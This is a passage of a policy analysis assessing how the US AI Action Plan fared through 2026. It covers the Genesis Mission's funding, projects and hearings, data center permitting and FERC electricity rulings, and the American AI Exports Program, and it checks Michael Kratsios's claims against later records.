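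The energy secretary builds and runs the platform and settles terms with outside partners, including who owns inventions from AI-directed experiments. Kratsios provides "general leadership". He brings in other agencies, coordinates their calls for research proposals, sets up fellowships with them and looks for foreign partners. His role is larger here than in most of the Action Plan, but he does not control the computers or the funding.

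The Genesis Mission started without new money. Scientific American's *U.S. Launches Apollo-Style Mission to Harness AI and Big Data* noted that the order set no budget and came after large cuts to federal research grants.

According to Zhang's *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission* (2026), the Energy Department published 26 challenges on 12 February 2026. The fuller list in the department's *Genesis Mission* also covers military goals, including nuclear deterrence and "American space superiority".

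### From RNA data to a prediction

One of the projects that the department chose in October 2026 concerns RNA, a molecule that carries genetic instructions and does several other jobs in the cell. RNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical units, and the shape it folds into affects what it does. Biologists now routinely read the order of the units, but working out the shape is much harder, so they know far more sequences than structures. The shortage of known structures also limits AI, because a model needs many examples of both to learn how a sequence leads to a structure.

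The University of California San Diego leads the project. Its team will expand the database of RNA structures five-fold and use it to train AI models, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Such models generally learn by predicting the shapes of known sequences and correcting their errors. They can then predict a likely shape for a new sequence without an experiment. Biologists can screen many candidates on a computer, make only the most promising ones in the laboratory, and add the new measurements to the database.

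The project uses sequences, measured structures and computing time to produce a larger database and a predictive model. Anyone could check whether the database had grown five-fold, and researchers could test the model on structures left out of its training data. It would take much longer to judge whether the department had achieved its eventual aim of engineering resilient crops and sustainable microbes.

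Other projects in the same round use AI differently. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a private company, will build a computer model, or "digital twin," of its SPARC fusion device so that engineers can try out operating plans. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory is leading work on a shared system to run particle accelerators autonomously, which is closer to the order's idea of an automated laboratory. The department now uses the term "Super Intelligence" for what the order called AI, though the RNA project does not require a system smarter than people.

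### Apollo, industry partners and a doubling of output

Kratsios was wrong, in terms of spending, to call Genesis the largest federal scientific effort since Apollo. Apollo cost about $25 billion at the time, or well over $200 billion in today's dollars. In January, Genesis had no defined budget, and its first awards, largely for national laboratories, totaled $320 million, according to *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025). Even the $5 billion that the White House announced in July is far less than the country spent on the Space Shuttle or the International Space Station, both of which came after Apollo.

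His claim is stronger if "largest" refers to the number of agencies and scientific fields. Apollo was mainly a NASA program with one destination, while Genesis covers fields from particle physics to agriculture. But most of that breadth was still to come when he made the claim, and he told Kennedy that adding agencies would be his priority for the next six months.

Kratsios made a more modest claim about industry partners, that more than 20 had "already agreed to be part of Genesis". Participation has since grown well beyond that. It was less clear what the partners would contribute. By July, members of the Genesis Mission Consortium, the mission's hub for public-private collaboration, had offered over $800 million, according to the American Institute of Physics newsletter *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026). Some of this may be in kind. Google, for example, committed $40 million in AI tokens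 and cloud credits. Researchers can use those but cannot pay a technician with them, and the credits probably cost Google less than their list price.

Kratsios said the partnerships mattered because companies pay for and conduct roughly 70% of American research and development, which totals about $1 trillion a year. His main goal, which he stated twice, is for Genesis to "double the output of US R&D in a decade". That would take growth of about 7% a year. If output is roughly proportional to spending, doubling the output of everyone except private companies would raise the national total by only about 30%. To reach the goal, Genesis would have to change research at pharmaceutical firms and chipmakers as well as at national laboratories and universities.

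The Energy Department worded the goal differently at the launch, aiming to "double the productivity and impact" of American research, according to McKenzie (2025) in *Trump Administration Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Boost Science through AI*. Productivity is output for a given amount of money or labor, so it can rise while total output falls. The distinction matters because the administration was proposing research cuts at the time. If productivity doubled but the country put a quarter less into research, output would rise by only half.

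Kratsios did not say how to measure either version. The order's annual reports must cover "measurable scientific advances, publications, and prototype technologies", but publications are a poor measure because AI makes papers much easier to write. Their number could double without a comparable gain in knowledge. Nextgov reported that Gil's list of measurable outcomes included frontier models designed for science, but building these research tools does not show that research has improved.

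A better test would be the time or cost of a defined task, such as finding a material with certain properties. Kratsios came close to proposing such a measure when he told Haridopolos that work that used to take years should take "months, weeks, or even days". The test would need a baseline from before Genesis. Without one, it will be very hard to tell in 2035 whether the country has met the goal.

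### What members asked for in January

Republicans asked most of the questions about Genesis, and they were enthusiastic. Babin asked what "specific short-term outcomes" to expect over the next two to three years. Kratsios described plans for participation rather than results, saying he hoped to bring in more agencies over the next year and to find foreign partners with something to offer. He said Genesis depends on pooling data, and that health agencies, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and NIST all hold data it could use.

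This plan was sensible but did not answer Babin's question. Kratsios could have cited the demonstration due in August, a specific outcome seven months away. When Babin asked about the mission's vision beyond its first decade, Kratsios returned to the goal of doubling output within that decade.

Kennedy said he was sponsoring a Genesis Act to put the executive order into law. Without a law, a future president could revoke the order, as Trump revoked Biden's AI order. Congress could also use the law to require reports to its committees. Kratsios described OSTP's role in the mission but said nothing about the bill. In June, Gil said that Genesis needed a bipartisan law and more research money from Congress if it was to last, according to Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026).

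The House had just passed a bill with $8.4 billion for the Energy Department's Office of Science, which supports work on supercomputing, quantum computing and AI. Franklin, who helps write the department's annual spending bill, asked which programs Congress should protect in future years. Kratsios named reactor demonstrations and Genesis, and he called full funding for Genesis "the biggest priority for our administration".

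He did not say how much full funding would be. The $8.4 billion does not indicate the amount, because it pays for the whole office, including physics and fusion research that began long before Genesis.

Mike Haridopolos, a Florida Republican, said the country needed something "almost like a Manhattan Project for AI" and gave Kratsios the rest of his time to describe what he needed from Congress. Kratsios asked for "the right funding mechanisms" and for policies that would let agencies share data. The order also makes the Manhattan Project comparison, which captures the urgency the administration wants but is less useful as a model for organizing the work. The wartime project had one goal, and its leaders could tell when they had reached it, whereas Genesis is a collection of hundreds of projects, many of which could succeed or fail independently.

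Whitesides criticized what was happening to the rest of science, not Genesis itself. He called the administration's treatment of American research "reprehensible" and feared another "catastrophic" budget proposal. Kratsios had earlier told Babin that the administration's proposed budgets kept AI research funding steady.

### Money, participants and results by late 2026

Kratsios largely achieved the two near-term aims he had given Babin. In June the Energy Department announced its first international partnership, a $1 billion research effort with Japan, according to the Potomac Officers Club, a networking group for federal contractors. The partnership will first develop laboratory systems that combine AI and robotics. On 22 July, at a Genesis summit in Washington, Kratsios announced that more than 15 agencies would contribute, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces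 More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). AIP put the number at 20. The National Institutes of Health joined with its own biomedical research program, described in NIH's *Statement on the Launch of the Bio Genesis Mission* (2026).

The summit also produced the mission's largest funding figure yet, more than $5 billion in "Federal commitments". A commitment differs from an appropriation, which is money Congress has provided by law. The sums below come from different stages of the funding process and partly overlap, so adding them up does not give the mission's budget.

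| Announced | Amount | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | $320 million | Energy Department | Awards, largely to national laboratories |
| June 2026 | $1 billion | Energy Department and Japan | Joint research effort |
| July 2026 | Over $250 million | Energy Department | Funding for the first research awards |
| July 2026 | Over $200 million | Defense Department, fiscal year 2026 | Department "on track" to commit it |
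| July 2026 | Over $1.3 billion | Defense Department, fiscal year 2027 | Planned before Congress had passed that year's spending bills |
| July 2026 | Over $100 million | NASA | Estimate for the next few years |
| July 2026 | Over $800 million | Consortium members | Contributions, possibly including services |
| October 2026 | $159 million | Energy Department | 12 Phase II awards |

The Defense Department's plan for 2027 equals about a quarter of the $5 billion, and in July it still depended on Congress. Other parts were relabeled research money that already existed. Scientific American's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* reported that the funds would come from NSF, NASA and other agencies and cover datasets and research facilities as well as awards. That may be a good use of the money, but it does not mean that American science has $5 billion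 more to spend.

Some coverage confused the pledge with the awards. The Next Web's *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* tied the $5 billion to the 278 projects that the Energy Department selected in July. According to AIP's figures, the largest award, $60 million over three years for AI in nuclear energy, made up about a fifth of the total for those projects, which implies a total of about $300 million. The other 277 would average less than $1 million each.

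The competition drew more than 5,000 applications, The Next Web reported, so fewer than 6% succeeded. Gil told Axios that it was the largest in the department's history. The 278 projects involved 342 institutions, including 142 universities, 157 companies and all but one of the national laboratories. With the October awards, the department counted 297 projects in the first year.

There is much less to report about scientific results. Gil said in October that the Phase II teams had "already demonstrated what is possible", but the department's project descriptions describe future work. Its announcement was about awards, so it does not show whether the platform met its August target. The lack of discoveries should not count heavily against Genesis yet, because most of the projects had been running for only a few months. By the autumn, Genesis had delivered research money to laboratories, which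 is more than the regulatory inquiry had achieved, but it had not delivered the faster science that the money is meant to produce.

### The July hearing and the argument over research cuts

A few hours after the summit opened, Kratsios testified before the full House Science Committee on research priorities for fiscal year 2027. In his written testimony, Kratsios (2026) called Genesis "the crown jewel of American AI for science" and said it would become the central hub for such work across the government. He also presented a new OSTP report, "Science: A New Golden Age", which recommends shifting federal support from established institutions toward individual scientists.

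Democrats were much harsher than in January. Lofgren (2026), in *Ranking Member Lofgren's Opening Statement at Hearing on OSTP's FY2027 Research Priorities*, accused the administration of "systematically destroying U.S. science". Lofgren said that major research universities had accepted 15% fewer PhD applicants for autumn 2026 than a year earlier, and that the number of American students admitted had fallen by 13%. The decline is also a serious problem for Genesis, which needs people who understand both AI and a scientific field.

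Lofgren's main accusation concerned NSF, which funds much of the basic research at American universities. Congress had rejected deep cuts to the agency, but she cited reports that the administration was "taxing" NSF's research divisions by up to 30% to fund its own priorities. She asked Kratsios where nearly $1 billion of NSF's money had gone, and whether any of the $5 billion for Genesis came from the agency's appropriation. Kratsios said he was not familiar with the details and referred her to NSF.

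That was a weak answer to the second question. His written testimony listed NSF first among the agencies joining Genesis, and he told the committee that day that NSF would supply part of the money. This isn't necessarily improper, because NSF can spend its appropriation on AI research. It could be improper if officials had moved money that Congress intended for other research into a program that OSTP chose.

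Two weeks later, Lofgren and Whitesides pressed that point in a letter to Kratsios (House Science Committee Democrats, 2026). They cited a Nature report that $300 million from NSF's mathematics and physical sciences budget was going to an OSTP-led program called Grand Research Challenges. They accused him of dodging questions about it and requested a briefing by 14 August. They raise a fair question about who authorized the program, but they do not show that the $300 million went to Genesis.

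At the hearing, Whitesides asked about grants, citing figures from Grant Witness, a project that tracks federal research awards. According to those figures, NSF had made 55% fewer grants in fiscal year 2026 than in 2024, worth 30% less in total. FedScoop's *OSTP's Kratsios denies White House influence over NSF grants decisions* reports that Kratsios said he would try to bring the numbers back up and denied that OSTP helped choose individual grants. Whitesides asked whether OSTP was involved in decisions about groups of grants. Kratsios said he did not know what that meant, and Whitesides called the answer "a little squishy".

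Republicans were again supportive. Haridopolos praised the administration's spending on space exploration and called it "a great year for science". Babin argued that NSF's reviewers were biased because university faculty lean liberal. Lofgren did not oppose large national projects, and said the committee agreed on supporting quantum computing and fusion. The parties disagreed mainly about what was happening to research outside such projects.

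Kratsios acknowledged at the hearing that total federal research funding would decline in 2027, Scientific American reported. Genesis may raise the productivity of the scientists it supports, but it cannot do much for laboratories that have lost their grants. Asad Ramzanali, OSTP's chief of staff under Biden, similarly told Tech Policy Press that Genesis should be part of a larger federal research portfolio, not a substitute for other agencies' work.

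The Energy Department has faced the same complaint about its own budget. In November, Gil disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). But if the department's research budget does not grow, larger AI awards will leave less for other work.

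## Data centers, permits and electricity

Kratsios claimed in January 2026 that efforts to clear away red tape for AI construction had been "enormously successful." That was at best premature, because no data center had yet entered FAST-41, the permit coordination program the administration had chosen to speed up such projects. The Permitting Council (2026), which runs the program, announced the first data center in April. Its developer expects construction to begin by January 2028.

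### The July 2025 permitting order

Trump signed Executive Order 14318 on the day the Action Plan came out. The order's text in the Federal Register, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), counts a facility as a "data center project" only if it needs more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI work. That is roughly what 80,000 American homes use on average. The order also covers what data centers depend on, such as transmission lines, gas pipelines, transformers, chips and power plants. It names gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal power, along with other sources that can run on demand, but not wind or solar.

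A data center or supporting project qualifies for help if its sponsor commits at least $500 million, if it adds more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand, if it protects national security, or if the secretary of defense, the interior, commerce or energy designates it. The secretaries have wide discretion over which projects to designate.

The order then tries to shorten several kinds of federal review.

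| Subject | What the order directs |
|---|---|
| Environmental reviews | Agencies list the types of action they already exempt from detailed review and help create new exemptions |
| Federal aid | Agencies presume that aid covering less than half of a project's cost does not trigger a review |
| Air, water and toxic substances | The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) changes its regulations to speed up permits |
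| Polluted former industrial sites | EPA identifies sites for reuse and writes guidance on reviewing them faster |
| Wetlands and waterways | The Army Corps of Engineers considers a standard nationwide permit for these projects |
| Endangered species | Agencies consult on ten years of common construction work together |
| Coordination | The Permitting Council publishes schedules and moves eligible projects into FAST-41 |

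The Commerce Department must also start an initiative to support qualifying projects financially, possibly with loans, grants, tax incentives or agreements to buy what they produce, though the order itself provides no money. Other agencies report to Kratsios, as director of OSTP, any existing aid that could help these projects.

The Army Corps and EPA each had 180 days, the Corps to review its permits and EPA to write its guidance on polluted sites. Both deadlines fell on 19 January 2026, five days after the hearing. Kratsios did not mention either task, though the agencies may have finished early.

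### FAST-41 and a data center near Richmond

FAST-41 takes its name from Title 41 of a 2015 transportation law, the Fixing America's Surface Transportation Act. A large project may need approvals from several federal agencies, each with its own schedule. Under FAST-41, the developer still needs every permit, but the agencies work to a single timetable, which they publish on an online dashboard. The Permitting Council coordinates the agencies and can press one that falls behind.

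The first data center in the program belongs to QTS, a developer owned by the investment firm Blackstone. QTS is building a campus in Henrico County, Virginia, where a single tenant will run AI workloads. Four of the 16 planned buildings were operating when QTS applied, according to the project notice in the US Army Corps of Engineers' *FAST-41 Postings by Agencies for QTS Richmond Technology Park Data Center 5*.

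The Army Corps leads the federal review because the next building, known as DC5, would affect 4.48 acres of forested wetland. QTS applied to the Corps on 13 February 2026, received its first comments on 4 March and replied nine days later. It will have to compensate for the wetland by paying for restoration elsewhere or arranging it itself. By October, agencies had completed two of the four reviews and permits, and the Permitting Dashboard's *QTS Richmond Campus 5 (RIC 5) Data Center 5 (DC5)* (2026) listed an estimated finish of 11 June 2027, about 16 months after the application.

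It is hard to tell whether 16 months is fast. In January 2026 the Corps approved wetland work for three earlier buildings on the same campus without any help from FAST-41, three months after Virginia's environmental agency approved it. But that work permanently affected only about 1.6 acres and was approved under a general permit, while DC5 needs an individual one. A fair test would compare DC5 with similar projects outside the program.

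A second project, the PORTS Technology Campus in Ohio, has since joined. The Wilson Center concluded that the two cases show that agencies are using the process, but not that permitting takes less time.

QTS also said in its notice that it was building six campuses at once for large cloud customers, with a combined capacity of nearly 4 gigawatts. In that notice, it sought FAST-41 coverage for only one of its projects. Kratsios was right if he meant that companies were building AI data centers very quickly, but it is harder to show that federal permitting reform contributed much to that speed.

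### Federal land

The order also makes federal land available for data centers. The Interior and Energy departments can authorize them on sites the departments select, and the Defense Department can lease space on military bases through competitions. A company that builds on this land avoids buying a site, but it has to negotiate with the agency and pass any safety and security reviews.

The Energy Department named 16 possible sites in April 2025, three months before the plan, so that list was not a result of it. The department later chose four for a first round. According to the Wilson Center, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, then picked the contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease at the Savannah River site in South Carolina. Amentum would build a data center there with its own power supply. As of late August 2026, the two sides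 had not finalized the lease, and the project still needed permits and safety reviews.

### State and local bottlenecks

Franklin asked Kratsios which federal statutes cause the worst delays, and how Congress could modernize permitting while respecting environmental review. Kratsios suggested looking at the National Environmental Policy Act, the Clean Air Act and the Clean Water Act, but he proposed no change to any of them. He said that most of the bottlenecks "come down to state and local provisions", according to Lima-Strong's transcript, and that the administration had done "everything we possibly can" on the federal side.

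He is probably right about where many of the delays arise. Local governments decide on zoning and building permits, and states regulate the utilities that serve data centers. A developer with a privately owned site that has no wetlands may need few federal approvals. That weakens his claim of enormous success, because relaxing federal rules will not speed up construction much if they were never the main obstacle. "Everything we possibly can" was also an odd description of an order whose deadlines had not all passed.

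The administration has limited means of pressuring the states. Even under its December order against state AI laws, Kratsios must leave most state rules on data center infrastructure out of his proposal to Congress. Local opposition has continued, and in July 2026 GovCIO Media's *One Year Later* noted concern among environmental groups and communities about how much energy and water data centers use.

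### McBride's question and power behind the meter

Sarah McBride, a Delaware Democrat, said at the hearing that countless constituents feared data centers would strain water and electricity supplies and raise their bills. She asked what the administration was doing for surrounding communities and whether it was funding liquid cooling, which uses fluid instead of air to carry heat away from chips. She said the technology could shrink a data center by up to 60% and cut energy consumption by up to 90%.

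The second figure makes sense only for the energy used for cooling. Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and better cooling does not remove the need to power them. Still, the saving could be worthwhile, especially in places that are short of power. Kratsios did not know the details but said it "sounds amazing" and suggested finding researchers to fund. He added that data center companies already have a strong incentive to become more efficient, but he did not address water.

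Most of his answer was about electricity bills, and part of it was about generation behind the meter. A generator behind the meter supplies a customer directly, so the power doesn't pass through the meter that measures what the customer draws from the grid. For example, a company can install gas turbines beside its servers or put the servers next to an existing power plant, which the industry calls co-location.

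The main attraction is speed, since the company may not have to wait for grid upgrades. Other customers are left with less power if the data center draws on an existing plant, but not if it uses a new generator, which adds to the total supply. Many sites also keep a grid connection as a backup, and someone has to pay for those lines even when the data center hardly uses them.

Kratsios told McBride that behind-the-meter generation "was banned" under Biden and that data centers had to use the larger grid "by law." He said the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates electricity transmission between states, had changed this under Trump.

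There was no such ban. PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid in a region from New Jersey to Illinois, already had rules for this kind of power. They let utilities and other grid customers subtract an unlimited amount of demand served by on-site generation from the demand used to set their transmission charges, the National Law Review explains. FERC took a narrower step under Biden in November 2024, when it rejected a proposal to supply more power to a co-located customer at a nuclear plant. In April 2025, with Trump in office, it clarified its reasoning and left the rejection in place, according to Troutman Energy Report's *Data Centers*.

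Kratsios may have been thinking of a December 2025 order in which FERC told PJM to write transparent rules for customers located beside power plants. Clear rules help data centers by making such projects easier to plan and finance. But the order also restricted a financial advantage for large sites by requiring PJM to revise its generous subtraction rule, for which FERC later accepted a threshold of 50 megawatts.

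That restriction is good for households, because other customers cover more of the cost when a large data center avoids transmission charges but still relies on the grid. Kratsios told McBride that on-site generation was "obviously" beneficial to ratepayers, but this is true only if the data center pays for whatever it still takes from the grid.

### Who pays for the new power

Kratsios based his other assurance to McBride on a social media post by Trump and a promise by Microsoft. A few days before the hearing, Trump had written that technology companies should pay for their own data center expansion. Kratsios said Microsoft then committed to pay 100% of generation costs whenever it builds a data center, and that the administration would work with other companies toward the same goal.

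Besides generation, a large new customer may require transmission lines and substations, and its demand can raise the market price of electricity for everyone in the region. A company can therefore pay its own bill in full and still raise its neighbors' bills, which makes promises to "pay our own way" difficult to judge unless they specify which costs they cover.

QTS made a similar statement in its FAST-41 application, writing that it funds all of its data centers' energy needs so that ratepayers do not pay for them. This is the company's description of its own policy, and a binding contract would protect customers better.

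Regulators have since tried to make such protection standard. In June 2026, FERC questioned whether PJM's rules did enough to stop costs from shifting to other customers. It pointed out that PJM had no standard contract making large users bear the costs and risks of the grid upgrades they need, according to Akin's *FERC Directs PJM Interconnection to Revise Tariff to Expedite Data Center Development* (2026).

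Developers sometimes delay or cancel data centers, and if a utility builds for one that never opens, its remaining customers may have to pay. The Energy Department raised this problem in October in a FERC filing that *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* (Howland, 2026) called rare. The department wanted PJM to be able to track each project continuously, so that the customers responsible for new power plants could bear the costs.

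PJM had also proposed to cut off power at times to large users that had not brought enough new generation to match their demand. FERC rejected most of that plan in October because it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory, as Howland (2026) reported in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*. The plan would have given data center companies a strong reason to finance new plants. Without it, their promises on generation still depended heavily on individual contracts and state regulators.

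### FERC's orders to the grid operators

Nick Begich, an Alaska Republican, asked what was holding back the physical expansion of AI. Kratsios answered that "the growing bottleneck has been power". One reason is the wait to connect to the grid. Before a data center can draw hundreds of megawatts, the grid operator has to study whether its lines and power plants can handle the load, and most operators designed their procedures for much smaller customers.

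The Energy Department had already taken up this problem before the hearing. On 23 October 2025, it sent FERC a proposal for standard rules covering sites of 20 megawatts or more, White & Case reported. The department argued that FERC had authority over large customers that connect directly to the interstate transmission system. It asked FERC to take final action by 30 April 2026, according to the *FERC Docket Tracker* (2026) from ACEG, a group that supports new transmission.

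FERC acted on 18 June, but it did not issue the national rule the department had requested. It sent separate orders to all six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction, telling them to justify their tariffs or propose changes. A tariff here is the operator's full set of rules and charges. The orders covered five subjects:

- faster applications and studies for transmission service
- protection against shifting costs to other customers
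- co-location and behind-the-meter generation
- new services for large users that can reduce their demand when the grid is short of power
- studies of power plants that serve large users nearby

In its order to PJM, FERC (2026) suggested defining a large user as a new commercial or industrial customer with peak demand of at least 50 megawatts at a single site. The department's threshold is 20 megawatts, so the orders would cover fewer sites.

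Sorg and Paullin (2026), in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*, judged that FERC had stopped short of what the administration wanted while keeping grid operators on a "short leash". Howland (2026) reported in *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision* that Commissioner David LaCerte said FERC would impose its own solutions if the operators failed to act. But the law firm Foley & Lardner pointed out that the June orders did not themselves change any tariff.

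FERC's decisions on the Southwest Power Pool, the grid operator for much of the Great Plains, had a more immediate effect. In January and June 2026, FERC approved new processes for connecting large electricity users to that grid. The operator proposed these changes itself, so the administration can claim only limited credit for them.

The grid operators had 60 days to respond to the June orders and could ask for up to 90 more, according to *FERC ANOPR Interconnecting Large Load* (2026), a presentation by NASUCA, the association of state consumer advocates. Patel (2026) reported in *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration* that several filed on 16 November and five had submitted reforms by 19 November. New York's operator had earlier told FERC it was aiming for about March 2027, according to a memo from the law firm Day Pitney.

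PJM proposed the biggest change described in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026). It would study new data centers and new power plants together in a single one-year review. This would let PJM see whether there would be enough supply for the new demand. In *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions*, Miller (2026) argued that the combined queue would slow down both. Miller works for an association of corporate energy buyers, whose members want quick connections, but the objection is reasonable because a delay in one part of a joint study could hold up the rest.

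### Small reactors and critical minerals

Kratsios told Franklin that the country was "very close" to commercially viable small modular reactors and that the Army believed it could have one working at a military facility by 2028. He did not name the base, the design or the builder.

Meeting the date would be a useful demonstration but would add little to the AI industry's power supply. Small modular reactors usually produce no more than 300 megawatts each, so the campuses that QTS alone was building would need about 13. A working reactor on a base would also not resolve the question of cost, since the Army may accept a high price for power that does not depend on the civilian grid.

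Franklin said the Energy Department spending bill, which had so far passed only the House, also contained just under $1.8 billion for demonstrations of small modular and other advanced reactors. Kratsios called continued funding for the demonstrations "absolutely critical", which suggests the reactors were not quite as close to commercial viability as he had said. The Wilson Center mentioned no new reactor in its August 2026 review of the plan's infrastructure work.

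Begich also asked about critical minerals, the materials that industry and the military need but could lose access to. He was worried about Chinese export restrictions and American mining regulation. Kratsios agreed that the country needed reliable supplies and more production at home. He said the Defense and Commerce departments were using powers such as those in the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president support and direct industrial production. He did not say which minerals were most urgent or address mining regulation.

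### New capacity by late 2026

The Energy Department also opened a funding program called SPARK, worth about $1.9 billion, largely to replace wires on existing transmission routes with ones that carry more power. This can be quicker than building a new line because the route already exists. But the department has to choose projects and utilities have to carry out the work before anyone gets more electricity.

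As of 27 August 2026, the Wilson Center found no completed data centers or delivered megawatts attributable to the Action Plan, and no measurable reduction in the time needed for permits or grid connections. It blamed the general difficulty of building infrastructure in the United States, not the administration. That is fair, since thirteen months is a short time to approve and build a power line, though Kratsios had declared success six months after the plan's release.

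The power shortage was still a serious concern in the autumn. At FERC's annual reliability conference on 21 October, grid officials and industry leaders discussed how new power plants and transmission lines were lagging behind demand from data centers, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM, FERC Focus on Large Load Challenges at Tech Conference* (2026). PJM's Christopher Pilong said data centers also make the grid harder to run reliably in spring and autumn, when demand used to drop, because they use almost the same amount of power all year.

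## AI exports and chip sales to China

The last priority Kratsios named in January was "exporting our technology to our partners around the world", mainly through the American AI Exports Program. He wanted foreign governments and companies to build their AI on American products before China could sell them its own. The administration had just made it easier to sell AI chips to China, and members of both parties questioned him about which technology should go abroad and to whom.

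### How the exports program works

Under Executive Order 14320, the Commerce Department selects packages of American AI products, and American officials then offer them to foreign buyers. A full package has to cover every layer of what the industry calls the AI stack. The list below draws on Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Launches American AI Exports Program*, a law firm's summary of the order, and on Commerce's later description of the applications:

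- chips, servers and other hardware
- data center services such as storage, cloud computing and networking
- data pipelines and labeling systems, which prepare the data that models use
- AI models and the software that protects them from attack
- applications for particular sectors

Few companies make all of this, so they apply as a consortium. An "anchor member" leads the consortium, which can have any number of members, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *Commerce Calls for Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026). Commerce calls this type of consortium "pre-set" because it offers a standing package to many possible buyers. Companies can also form an "on-demand" consortium for a single deal and supply only the layers the buyer needs.

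The commerce secretary chooses the packages after consulting the secretaries of state, defense and energy and the director of OSTP, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches Call for Proposals for American AI Exports Program*. As OSTP director, Kratsios therefore has a formal say in the selection but does not make the final decision.

The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) offers selected consortia priority advocacy by American officials, help with export licenses and referrals for financing, but selection does not come with money. A group chaired by the secretary of state coordinates the financing, which could come from the Export-Import Bank or the Development Finance Corporation, two federal lenders that can provide credit and insurance, including against political risk.

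Suppose a foreign health ministry wants AI tools for its hospitals. An American trade official shows the ministry the designated packages, but the companies still have to persuade it to choose one. The anchor company then negotiates the contract. To make the offer more attractive, Commerce gives priority to any export license for the chips, and a federal lender may help the ministry pay.

### Why most buyers would not train their own models

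Begich asked Kratsios which places in the world were best prepared for AI infrastructure. Kratsios said the administration was still deciding where to focus the program, and he warned against simply looking for cheap power, citing the difference between training and inference. Training creates a model, and for the most advanced models it takes huge numbers of chips working together for weeks or months. Inference uses a finished model to answer questions or do other work.

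In Lima-Strong's transcript, Kratsios said that only the United States, China and "maybe a couple others" wanted to build training clusters. He said most countries needed enough inference capacity for their hospitals, government offices and consumer applications, so the export packages should be "small enough and economical enough" for individual countries.

This is a sensible view of most buyers. A country can start running inference with a few servers and add more as demand grows, while a frontier training run is very expensive and risky. Smaller packages are also less of a security risk because they contain less computing power that could be diverted.

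Some of the largest sales may still go to the exceptions. In November 2026, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* described an agreement to allow exports of "tens of billions of dollars" of advanced chips to Qatar. Even at $50,000 per chip, $20 billion would buy 400,000 chips, far more than a country of about three million people is likely to need for its own hospitals and ministries. A site with that many chips could train large models or serve customers in many other countries.

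In his written testimony, Kratsios also promised to help countries develop "sovereign AI capabilities with American technology". Sovereign AI usually means AI that a country controls itself, and an American package can provide only part of that control. The buyer may own the data center and keep its data at home, but it will need American permission to buy more chips and will depend on American companies for updates. That dependence is a risk for buyers, since the administration temporarily limited foreign access to an Anthropic model in June 2026.

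### From "soon" to 33 packages

In January Kratsios had promised a request for proposals "soon" and a formal launch "in the coming months". Commerce had already announced the program's launch on 21 October 2025, the order's 90-day deadline, but at that stage it was only asking for comments on how the program should work, and companies could not yet apply.

The U.S. Department of Commerce announced the request for proposals reasonably soon, on 16 March 2026, and invited applications from 1 April to 30 June (*Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals*, 2026). Its International Trade Administration, which was in charge, received 78 applications.

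On 16 November, ten months after the hearing, Commerce named the first 33 packages, as Stan (2026) reported in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*. The program had a new name by then because another Trump order had replaced "AI" with "SI", for "Super Intelligence", in federal documents. According to the Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* (2026), 19 companies lead the 33 consortia, including Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake. Some must therefore lead more than one.

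Salesforce's package, for example, runs on the company's existing cloud system, with data management from Informatica. Customers use AI agents through Salesforce's Agentforce platform, and the agents can run on models from Salesforce or other companies. Salesforce says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries.

That last detail raises a problem that Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) had identified in June in *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*. They urged the administration to use the program for economic statecraft, not simply to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. A company that already sells to 30 governments may not need Washington's help to sell to another. A better test of the program would be a sale that depended on federal help, such as one in a country about to choose a cheaper Chinese system.

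There was little evidence on this by early December. In August, the Wilson Center had found no public agreement with a partner country and no federal financing for a selected package. The 33 packages were less than three weeks old by early December, so it would be unfair to expect many signed contracts.

Companies could apply with on-demand deals from 30 November. These are closest to the "modular" packages in Kratsios's testimony, because a buyer that already has data centers might want only models and applications. The first round had required full-stack packages, which made it less flexible than his description suggested.

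### AI diplomacy and the Huawei argument

Kratsios gave no examples of the resistance to "global AI governance" that he reported at the United Nations, the G7 and APEC, and no member asked for any. His remarks at APEC's 2025 meeting of digital and AI ministers, as the Wilson Center summarizes them, were largely a sales pitch. He called the United States the prospective "global partner of choice" and promoted open models as a way for countries to protect their privacy and sovereignty.

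Kratsios is open to some international agreements on AI. Beyer reminded him at the hearing that during Trump's first term he had led American work on the voluntary AI recommendations of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. The administration has since taken a similar approach, working with willing partners mainly through Pax Silica, a State Department initiative on AI supply chains.

In June 2026, 35 countries signed a statement on AI opportunity at the second Pax Silica summit. The talks covered chips, critical minerals, the security of AI infrastructure and common standards. In August the State Department started a program to speed up trade in AI-related materials with allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026). Such a coalition can help secure minerals or chip factories, but it is much less useful for any risk that requires China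 to accept limits too.

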